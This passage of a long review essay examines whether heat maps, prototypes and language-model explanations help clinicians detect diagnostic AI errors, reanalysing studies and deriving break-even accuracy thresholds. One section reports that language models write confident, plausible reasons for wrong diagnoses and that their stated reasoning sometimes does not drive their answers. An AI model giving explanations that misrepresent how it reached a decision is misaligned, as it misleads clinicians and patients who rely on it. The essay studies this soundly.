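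On average, the neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% when they saw the model's answer and 88.5% when they also saw the map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 88.0%, so the neurosurgeons who saw both its answer and the map did about as well as if they had simply copied its answers.

The team also published counts of who was right at each stage. The results look less favourable when the 759 decisions are split by whether the model was right.

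| | Decisions | Right alone | Right with model's answer | Right with map too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 670 | 576 (86.0%) | 612 (91.3%) | 616 (91.9%) |
| Model wrong | 89 | 50 (56.2%) | 42 (47.2%) | 43 (48.3%) |

The model's answer led the neurosurgeons to correct 36 of their own mistakes and to abandon eight correct answers. They came out ahead because the model was right much more often than it was wrong. If they followed a weaker model just as readily, the change in their accuracy would be roughly

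$$\text{change} = 0.054\,q - 0.090\,(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the model's accuracy. The first number is the share of decisions that improved when the model was right (36 of 670), and the second is the share that got worse when it was wrong (8 of 89). The change is zero when $q$ is about 0.63. At a hospital where the model's accuracy fell below 63%, neurosurgeons who behaved this way would do better without it. This is a rough figure, since it rests on only eight harmful changes, and people might follow a poor model less once they had seen it fail.

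The heat maps prompted 13 further changes, nine right and four wrong. A heat map would be most valuable where the neurosurgeon and the model had made the same mistake, because nothing else on the screen suggests a problem. After seeing the model's answer, the neurosurgeons shared its mistake in 47 decisions, and the map led them to correct three. It also led them to abandon two correct answers that matched the model's.

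Jin and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no reasons or descriptions of clinical features that would help a doctor recognise a wrong answer. Before showing each map, the team asked whether the neurosurgeon wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of scans. They were more likely to say yes when they disagreed with the model. In a hospital where opening the map was optional, a doctor who made the same mistake as the model would probably not open it.

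### A heat map before the diagnosis

Most experiments show the heat map after the model's answer or together with it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed the map first, so that its effect could be seen separately from the answer's. Ninety-four radiographers and radiography students looked for abnormalities on radiographs of the arm and hand. The model had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations.

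| | No help | After the heat map | After the model's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the model was right, the map made no difference to clinicians' accuracy, but the diagnosis raised it by 13 points. When the model was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, and 3.5 of those points were lost before clinicians saw the diagnosis, though the fall was not statistically significant. On examinations that contained an abnormality, however, the map significantly lowered accuracy, from about 66% to 58%, before the diagnosis raised it to 72%.

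Students were more easily misled than qualified radiographers. When the model was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3. Both groups said at the end that they trusted the AI less than at the start.

These figures come from a weak test. Each participant saw only three examinations, 43% of them used a mobile phone, and their unaided accuracy was around 52% on a question with two possible answers. In addition, the percentages after the diagnosis refer to whole examinations, while the earlier ones refer to single images. Still, across all the examinations, Rainey and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed after participants saw the heat map (from 52.2% to 52.8%) but rose to 60.6% after they saw the model's diagnosis.

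### Highlighted regions against prototypes

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest radiographs. In the experiment, 220 radiologists, internists and emergency physicians read films with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the region of the film that supposedly supported the advice, while others saw a prototype, a typical example of the diagnosis from earlier patients.

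| | Highlighted region | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians made better diagnoses with highlighted regions when the advice was right, and they spent less time considering it. But they also accepted advice with a highlighted region more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, about three in four diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation.

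The better results with regions when the advice was right are therefore not evidence that regions help people judge the advice. A region on the film shows the reader where to look, which makes good advice easy to confirm. A prototype takes more effort because the reader has to decide whether two films are alike in the way that matters. Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than advice alone.

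The kind of explanation also had no detectable effect on how useful the physicians said the advice was, so a hospital that had collected only their opinions would have missed the 7.5-point difference in accuracy.

### More detail and less accuracy

In some experiments, clinicians made worse decisions when they had more information. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, showed breast images to 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists and oncologists, who classified each one as healthy, benign or malignant. They completed five rounds of ten images, with no help in the first round and a little more in each later round.

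| Information from the AI | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% |
| Diagnosis with probabilities | 74.1% |
| The same, with the tumour's location | 66.3% |
| The same, with high- and low-confidence areas | 66.8% |

Clinicians did better in all four rounds with the AI than in the round without it. But adding the tumour's location lowered their performance by about seven points, which was statistically significant. Clinicians also took longer to use the most detailed version and found it harder to understand than the plain diagnosis.

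The cause of the fall is uncertain. Everyone did the rounds in the same order, so tiredness or harder images in the later rounds could have caused it. A separate network outlined the tumour, so the outline was a second prediction and did not show how the classifier had reached its answer. A badly drawn outline might have led clinicians to reject a correct diagnosis.

Rezaeian and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, but there is no sign in their figures that the clinicians became too compliant. Agreement with the AI barely changed when the location appeared and was lower in the most detailed version. The AI was 81% accurate, better than the clinicians in any of these rounds, so the clinicians may have lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice.

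### Readers who got worse

An average can also hide differences between clinicians. In the Oxford study of fetal age, by Nicolson and colleagues, ten clinicians looked at ultrasound images of the fetal head. Their estimates were wrong by 23.5 days on average without help, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw prototype explanations. The last improvement was not significant. When the explanations were added, six of the ten clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse. Two of those four got worse by about a day at most, and the other two by 4.4 and 4.6 days.

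The clinicians' comments may partly explain these results. One of those who improved most said that seeing the relevant area had increased their trust and understanding. With the explanations, the share of this clinician's estimates that matched the model's range rose from 49% to 98%. The clinician whose estimates became 4.4 days less accurate said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and their agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%. The one whose estimates became 4.6 days less accurate said only that it was interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion.

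An estimate of age is rarely exactly right, so the team defined over-reliance by comparing the model's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate. Suppose a clinician estimates 150 days, the model estimates 170, and the clinician changes their answer to 160. The change is appropriate if the true age is 168 days, because the model was closer, but it is over-reliance if the true age is 148, because the clinician's first estimate was closer. A clinician who stays at 150 when the true age is 168 has relied on the model too little.

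The team measured the size of each move as well:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{model's estimate}}$$

In the example this is (150 − 160) / (150 − 170), or 0.5, so the clinician moved halfway to the model's figure. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 65.8% to 69.2%. Neither change was significant. With explanations, clinicians ignored good advice about twice as often as they followed bad advice.

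Nothing the team knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, but with only ten people, the team would have had trouble detecting any but a very strong pattern. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye. The model's average error was 9.4 days, far smaller than the clinicians', so almost anything that made them follow it more would have improved their estimates.

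### An emergency department

Few researchers have studied explanations during the care of real patients. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm used in a San Diego emergency department during the first wave of the pandemic. The algorithm coloured each point on a chest X-ray according to the probability of pneumonia there. Its developers had trained it on 22,000 annotations by radiologists, so the coloured map was the model's actual output, not a post-hoc explanation of a separate score.

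The 45 emergency physicians in this study answered survey questions about individual films, and in a fifth of their responses they said the algorithm had affected their decisions. Albert Hsiao, one of the study's authors, similarly said in ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department* that emergency doctors found the tool useful in a quarter of patients. Ud Din and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the result when they report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, which they treat as a warning from real practice about experimental results.

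A physician's report that a tool affected a decision does not show whether the decision improved. To measure that, the team would have needed each physician's diagnosis before and after seeing the map, and a reliable final diagnosis to compare both with.

### Acceptance as a measure of success

Some studies count how often clinicians accept a program's advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) involved 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the advice, which came as a bare result, with SHAP values, or with an explanation in clinical terms. The clinicians accepted the advice more often with the clinical explanation than with either of the other forms. Those who trusted the system or were satisfied with it also accepted the advice more often.

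Higher acceptance is an improvement only if clinicians become more selective. Suppose a program gives right advice for 80 patients and wrong advice for 20, and a better-written explanation raises acceptance of both kinds from 60% to 80%. Clinicians then accept 16 more pieces of right advice and four more of wrong advice. If acceptance had risen only for the right advice, the explanation would have helped them judge it. The overall acceptance rate rises in both cases, so it can't show whether clinicians became more selective, and a vendor could present either result as a success.

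### Fifty-one studies of medical imaging

Much of the wider literature has the same weakness. Ud Din and colleagues sorted the results of 51 imaging studies by outcome in their 2026 systematic review. The table covers studies that explicitly measured an outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
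| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, including over-reliance | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The figures for clarity, trust and usefulness are overwhelmingly favourable, but they come largely from ratings. The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions are weaker evidence for explanations than they appear, because they also include benefits from the AI's answer. The review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as one of these results, although 5.2 of those 6 points came before anyone had seen a heat map.

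The studies also tended to be small, with a median of ten evaluators. The review rated 31 of them (60%) as having a high risk of bias, but this partly reflects their size, because any study with fewer than ten clinicians received that rating automatically. In 21 studies, researchers collected expert impressions or survey answers without checking whether explanations changed anyone's diagnosis.

The review finds example-based explanations more promising than heat maps, but its strongest evidence is a study of 118 people who were not medical experts. They preferred altered images to heat maps and reported more trust in the system. Those results are weak evidence that altered images would help a radiologist catch more errors.

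Only six studies tested safety explicitly, for instance by including cases the model had got wrong. Two had positive results, and both made the clinician do some of the reasoning. In one, the accuracy of 16 readers rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases instead of a heat map. In the other, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. Both studies have the same lead author, so other groups still need to repeat them. Among the other studies, coloured heat maps made no difference to 16 orthopaedists, and a study of six clinicians had mixed results because explanations raised their confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

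One of the two negative results comes from the breast-imaging experiment, where accuracy fell but agreement with the AI did not rise. The other comes from *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), which asked ten clinicians whether they agreed with a model's advice to admit COVID-19 patients or send them home. Each clinician assessed ten cases, including five that the researchers chose because the model was wrong about them. The clinicians agreed with the model 86% of the time.

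The 86% agreement rate covers all 100 assessments, although the review describes it as agreement on the wrong cases. The clinicians accepted 86 predictions, of which at most 50 were correct, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%). The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations were to blame. It also counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable.

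Neither study establishes that explanations increase over-reliance, and the two small positive studies do not establish that better designs prevent it. The review has very little evidence in either direction on over-reliance, the question that matters most for overriding a model.

### Why liking an explanation is poor evidence that it helps

Clinicians often like an explanation because it agrees with them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, a clinician praised a SHAP chart because it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another participant said they did not know what a SHAP value was. If the clinician and the model have made the same mistake, a chart that lists the variables the clinician expected makes the mistake harder to notice.

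Clinicians can also prefer an explanation because it is easy to read. SHAP was the favourite of the three methods that Bergomi and colleagues tested. The two clinicians they timed spent an average of 17 seconds on it, less than on either of the others. The researchers suspect that this ease encourages over-reliance. Even the two clinicians who described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed with 90% of the predictions.

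In one study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's outputs. Ud Din and colleagues rate the study as having a low risk of bias.

Ratings of single heat maps have the same problem. The neurosurgeons scored each map from 0 to 10 for how well it matched their own judgement. The average score was 3.1 for a scan the model had graded correctly and 6.7 for one it had graded wrongly, although Jin and colleagues have doubts about the second scan's reference label. They picked these scans as illustrations, so the scores show that clinicians can rate a map higher when the model is wrong than when it is right, but not how often this happens.

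The Oxford study is the main evidence on the other side. Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to reduce their error more, with a correlation of 0.74. Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians knew whether the explanations were helping. But the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so anyone persuaded by the explanations to follow it was likely to improve. If the model had been less accurate than the clinicians, the same persuasion would have made their estimates worse.

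## Written explanations from language models

A heat map shows where a model found evidence, but not what the evidence was. A language model can put a reason into words, such as "irregular border", which a clinician can compare with the image. In some systems, a diagnostic network classifies the image and a separate language model writes reasons for the result. In others, one language model that can read images makes the diagnosis and explains it.

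### Reasons for another model's answer

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, trained networks to diagnose photographs of skin and used a separate language model to explain the diagnoses. They gave each photograph and the network's diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, and prompted it for the reason. GPT-4V received none of the network's internal numbers, so it could not base its explanation on how the network had reached the diagnosis. It could only pick out features in the photograph that fitted the label. If the network had responded to pink lighting, as one of the skin classifiers in DeGrave and colleagues' audit did, the explanation might still have cited the mole's border and symmetry.

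GPT-4V wrote reasons for wrong labels in the same way as for right ones. The prompt limited its answer to criteria it was certain of, which excluded evidence against the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt's wording may have made the text sound more confident.

In one case, the network misclassified a dysplastic nevus, an unusual-looking but benign mole, as melanoma. The explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Benign moles can have this feature too, so a reader who checked the explanation against the photograph might well have agreed with it and accepted the wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described signs that were absent, but often included criteria that the lesion only partly met or that were hard to see.

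### Reasons for the model's own answer

When the same model diagnoses and explains, the explanation comes from the system that made the decision, but it can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the image and the words before it. Reasons written after the answer therefore cannot have influenced it. If the model writes the reasons first, the answer may depend on them, or the model might have given the same answer whatever reasons it wrote.

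Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, did so with LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two small medical models that answer questions about radiology images:

1. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer.
2. Another language model changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, for instance from an enlarged heart to a normal one, and recorded the answer that the edited text implied.
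3. The researchers put the edited text where the model's own reasoning would normally stand, and the model continued from there to an answer.

The table covers questions with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no, where the edit should have changed the answer.

| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed to match the edit | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Answer stayed the same | 23.8% | 38.4% |
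| Matched, when the edit added or removed a finding | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Matched, when the edit swapped left and right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the text without changing its clinical meaning altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of the two models' answers, so the models were mostly responding to the content. But in about a quarter of cases for one model and over a third for the other, the answer did not depend on the detail the researchers had changed. The left–right figures rest on only 29 and 38 questions, but they are still a concern because a clinician could read "left lung" in the explanation when the side had little to do with the answer.

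Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how the test is done. When Bhowal and Mahanta supplied the same edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med's answers matched it 33.3% of the time instead of 73.5%. A vendor that reports a single faithfulness score should say how it made the edits and where it put them.

A model could pass this test and still give a false account of the image, because the test covers only the step from the text to the answer, not the step from the image to the text. Suppose a model responds to a chest drain in the image, but writes that the edge of a collapsed lung is visible and reports a pneumothorax. If researchers edit the text to say that no lung edge is visible, the answer may change to "no pneumothorax". The model would then pass, even though its explanation did not mention the drain.

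Some evidence suggests that models' written explanations draw only weakly on the image. *S-Chain* (2025) reports that medical models often named the right anatomy but made little use of the coordinates of the relevant region, and their reasoning was sometimes incomplete or invented. Bhowal and Mahanta describe work by Moll and colleagues, who added cues such as a fake radiologist's opinion to questions about chest films. Text cues changed the models' explanations more than image cues did.

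Bhowal and Mahanta tested only two small models, and no clinician checked the edits. Larger commercial models may behave differently, but a hospital would have trouble finding out because the test requires inserting text into the model's reasoning, which a vendor may not allow.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues also measured how written explanations affect people's decisions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures here come from the December 2025 preprint. In the first of two experiments, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether the mole was a melanoma or harmless. The network was right about exactly ten of the 12.

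The team randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. All four showed the network's prediction and its confidence. One showed nothing else, one added a Grad-CAM heat map, one added similar images from the training data, and one added GPT-4V's written explanation. Some participants gave their own answer before seeing the display, and others saw it from the start.

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

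| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if the extra material made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge it. Results with written explanations did not differ statistically significantly from results with the prediction alone when the AI's right and wrong answers were analyzed separately. However, the gap between results for right and wrong answers was significantly wider with written explanations (34.5 points) than with the prediction alone (23.2 points).

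The quality of the text made less difference than it should have. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people still gained roughly 9 to 12 points more from text than from poor heat maps or poorly chosen similar images. In these cases the text led people to the right answer, but they apparently accepted it without noticing that its reasons were weak.

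### How accurate the model has to be

The break-even calculation for the neurosurgeons works here too. With $q$ again as the model's accuracy, the expected change for lay users, in points, is

$$13.4\,q - 21.1\,(1-q) = 34.5\,q - 21.1$$

This is zero when $q$ is 21.1/34.5, or about 0.61. With a model that is right less than 61% of the time, these users would do better with no help at all. The same calculation for prediction alone gives $23.2\,q - 14.6$. Subtracting one from the other shows how much the text adds:

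$$(34.5\,q - 21.1) - (23.2\,q - 14.6) = 11.3\,q - 6.5$$

The text therefore improves on prediction alone only when the model is right more than about 58% of the time.

| Model accuracy | Written explanation | Prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 83.3% | +7.7 | +4.7 |

The last row matches the experiment, where the model was right 83.3% of the time and the observed gains were 7.7 and 4.8 points. This match shows only that the published figures are consistent with each other, because the same decisions produced all of them. The other rows depend on the same assumption as for the neurosurgeons, that people would follow a weaker model just as readily.

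Showing only the prediction gives a higher average accuracy than no help when the model is right more than 63% of the time, and adding the written explanation then raises the average further. The objection to written explanations for lay users therefore has to rest on the harm caused by errors. Averages count every answer equally, but someone who wrongly dismisses a melanoma may die of it. If each answer lost to wrong advice mattered three times as much as each answer gained from right advice, the model would need to be right 83% of the time to break even, which is almost exactly its accuracy in the experiment.

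*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, found a similar trade-off among 257 medical students in China. The students gave probabilities for possible diagnoses before and after seeing advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Compared with advice alone, explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. On these figures, explanations help on average if the model is right more than about 52% of the time.

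The paper reports a net benefit of 3.2 points, but that is roughly the gain from right advice alone (0.734 × 4.3). Subtracting the harm from wrong advice (0.266 × 4.6) leaves about 1.9 points. Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was from how far they changed their probabilities. With explanations, the students behaved as if the AI were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. They gave wrong advice somewhat less weight, but still more than the AI's 73.4% accuracy justified.

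### Did physicians resist the errors?

In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a much harder task. Each physician saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses per photograph. Most photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin, and the rest showed one of 30 others. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

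Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. The AI raised this by 21.5 points on average.

| Display | Change in physicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 |
| With heat map | +21.6 |
| With similar images | +21.0 |
| With written explanation | +17.7 |

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the published study, Zewe reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction. In the preprint, they did 8.1 points better with the prediction alone than with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% interval ran from 20.7 points in favour of prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the text). The physicians clearly benefited from the prediction, but the ranking of the displays could be due to chance.

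When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever display they saw. But their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could fall by at most 11.5 points, even if they all copied every wrong answer. The lay participants started at about 70% and had far more to lose. The accuracy figures therefore cannot support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors, or Zewe's statement that they caught them.

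For example, suppose 100 physicians see a rash caused by Lyme disease and the AI calls it eczema. Without help, 11 would have said Lyme disease and 89 would have given various wrong diagnoses. If all 89 switch to eczema and the other 11 keep their answer, accuracy stays at 11%, even though most of the group adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. We would need to know how often physicians' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one to tell whether they caught its errors.

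Xu and colleagues do report a measure of deference, but it has a related problem because it partly captures how much participants knew. They count participants as deferential if they gave no right answers in the cases where the AI was wrong. With two such cases, someone who ignored the AI completely would be counted as deferential 78% of the time if their accuracy was 11.5%, but only 9% of the time if it was 70%.

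This complicates two of the study's other findings. The team gave the same task to 320 medical students, and a larger share of the students than of the physicians were deferential. Deferential participants were also less accurate before they saw the AI. Both results might mean that less skilled people trust the AI more, but both would also appear if less skilled people just got more answers wrong. Khanna and colleagues offer better evidence that uncertain people are easier to sway, because they measured how far the students' answers moved. Among students who were least sure of their first diagnosis, advice with an explanation added 13.8 points when it was right and subtracted 14.4 when it was wrong.

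Written explanations may have helped the physicians judge which of their own diagnoses to trust. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without any AI, and it was also higher with the text when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist, even if the text has not improved the diagnoses themselves.

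### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The best result for written explanations comes from a radiology experiment that did record how often doctors gave the same wrong answer as the model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. GPT-4 made its own diagnoses and wrote the explanations for them.

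One group of radiologists had no help. Another saw a short answer with little or no explanation, a third saw five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, and the last saw step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. In the table, "wrong advice followed" covers cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. For the ranked list, accuracy and advice refer to GPT-4's first choice.

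| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no help | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from the short answer, but this difference was not significant after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

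Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice 30.4% of the time when they could read its step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time when they got the short answer. This does not support Spitzer and colleagues' argument that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. However, the step-by-step figure is based on 28 of 92 decisions, made by 23 radiologists on four cases, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

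The radiologists were also no less likely to agree with a correct GPT-4 diagnosis when its step-by-step explanation was wrong. They gave the same diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the explanation was wrong and 90.8% of the time when it was right. These figures provide no evidence that they used the reasoning to check the diagnosis. They may have recognised the disease from the scan and paid little attention to the text.

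The comparison with the ranked list gives more support to Spitzer and colleagues' reading, since radiologists followed the list's wrong first choices 80% of the time. But they followed wrong short answers about as often as wrong step-by-step explanations, so the list may have misled them without the reasoning having helped them catch errors. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. Length probably doesn't explain the difference, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189. GPT-4 also got different cases wrong in each format, and some of its errors may have been more convincing than others.

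Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 15 with a short answer. The extra case is worth 5 percentage points, so it would account for much of the 7.2-point difference if few radiologists could have solved it alone. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

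They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference, and it also has fewer cases in which to detect an effect. A separate analysis kept all the cases, adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, and still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The format itself may therefore have helped, perhaps by making correct advice more convincing. GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups, so radiologists could have improved just by following it more often, as could clinicians in the fetal-age study.

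### Text against heat maps on chest films

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest films but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 films, 20 with each kind of display: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, and with both. The suggestion was right for 70% of the films.

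The same network supplied all the suggestions. It wrote the explanations using its internal numerical representation of the film and the finding it had already chosen. Its developers had trained it on sentences from real radiology reports, so it learned how radiologists justify a finding, which may not be how the network reached its own.

Across all the films, accuracy was similar with the four displays. When the suggestion was wrong, participants did 6.2 points worse with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points worse than with both. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, and an average of 63.8% of the time with the other displays. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, participants did better with text than with heat maps because they were more likely to accept the suggestion anyway.

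Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation can score well on this scale while supporting a wrong diagnosis, for instance by accurately describing a hazy area in the lung but attributing it to the wrong disease. When wrong suggestions came with relatively accurate explanations, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with them than when they saw no explanation. Making a language model describe images more accurately could therefore make some of its wrong diagnoses harder to reject.

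Kayser and colleagues found that combining text with a heat map raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when correct suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions came with poor ones. Across all the films, the benefit disappeared. A clinician cannot know beforehand whether the quality of an explanation matches the quality of the advice.

The participants liked the text best, even though they did worst with it when the AI was wrong. About 78% ranked it first or second of the four displays, and heat maps came last on average. They also thought the model with heat maps was less accurate than the model with text, but the two were equally accurate.

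The format of written explanations can also affect trust. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 22 general practitioners explanations of lung diagnoses as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or text with the key evidence highlighted. The practitioners trusted the highlighted text most, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy was above 95% even with the less reliable version of the AI, so there was little room for any format to improve it.

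### Advice before or after the first diagnosis

A hospital can also choose when the clinician sees the AI's advice. In Xu and colleagues' study, one group gave a diagnosis, then saw the advice and answered again. The other group saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, among both lay people and physicians.

Most groups that saw the advice first had a larger share of deferential participants. Among lay people the increase averaged 8.4 points, though it was not statistically significant for any display. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, with written explanations. Because the team assigned the order at random, differences in skill should matter less here than in the comparison of physicians with students. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, so 19 points is roughly four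 people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance to errors. That is plausible, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

Zewe's article suggests having users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, and did little when given afterwards. Both make sense if early advice has more influence. It would then raise accuracy when the tool is usually right, but also make the tool's mistakes harder to catch. A clinician whose job is to catch those mistakes has good reason to make a diagnosis first, which also leaves a record of what they thought before seeing the AI's.

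## Judging a system before a hospital adopts it

A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool can ask the vendor to explain individual outputs, to show how often they are right, or both. Researchers disagree about which request matters more. Neither the FDA's guidance nor the EU's AI Act requires an image-reading tool to explain individual outputs.

### Explanation or validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to achieve their goals of building trust, making decisions transparent and reducing bias when a doctor is deciding about one patient. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, which means testing the model on new patients from the training hospitals and on patients from other hospitals. They also warn against requiring explanations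 for clinical models.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues took a similar position the same year in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They argue that doctors who read a post-hoc explanation may feel they understand the model when they understand only the separate method that produced the explanation. They want regulators to focus on evidence that a tool is safe and effective, including clinical trials where appropriate.

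Later experiments mostly support both papers. Heat maps did not clearly protect hospital doctors against a biased model, and in Hanoi they were worse than the model's confidence margin at separating right flags from wrong ones. But there are three good replies.

Validation measures how often a tool is right across many patients, but a clinician has to decide about one. If 80% of a tool's flags are right, the radiologist looking at a flag still doesn't know whether it is one of the other 20%. Breaking the results down by machine, age or the presence of a chest drain reduces the uncertainty but cannot remove it. An explanation can help the radiologist judge a particular flag only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. A hospital can find out whether it does only by testing the explanation on patients whose diagnoses are already known.

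Validation can also miss faults such as the asthma rule and some of the COVID-19 shortcuts, which people found by examining the models. This is a good reason for a buyer to ask whether anyone has audited the model for shortcuts, but it doesn't justify putting a heat map on every radiologist's screen. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is about decisions for individual patients, so it doesn't rule out using explanations in an audit.

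Patients and courts may also be owed reasons. A patient whose cancer a hospital missed can fairly ask why, and hearing that the tool is right 94% of the time doesn't explain the mistake. However, a plausible explanation that misdescribes the model would give the patient a false reason. The doctor can truthfully say what they saw on the film, what the tool reported and why they followed it. To check that account, a court would need a record of the score, the threshold, the software version and the doctor's diagnosis before and after seeing the output. If the model is interpretable, the record can also include its actual calculation. For an image network, a reliable log is probably more useful than a heat map.

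### The US test of an independently reviewable recommendation

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
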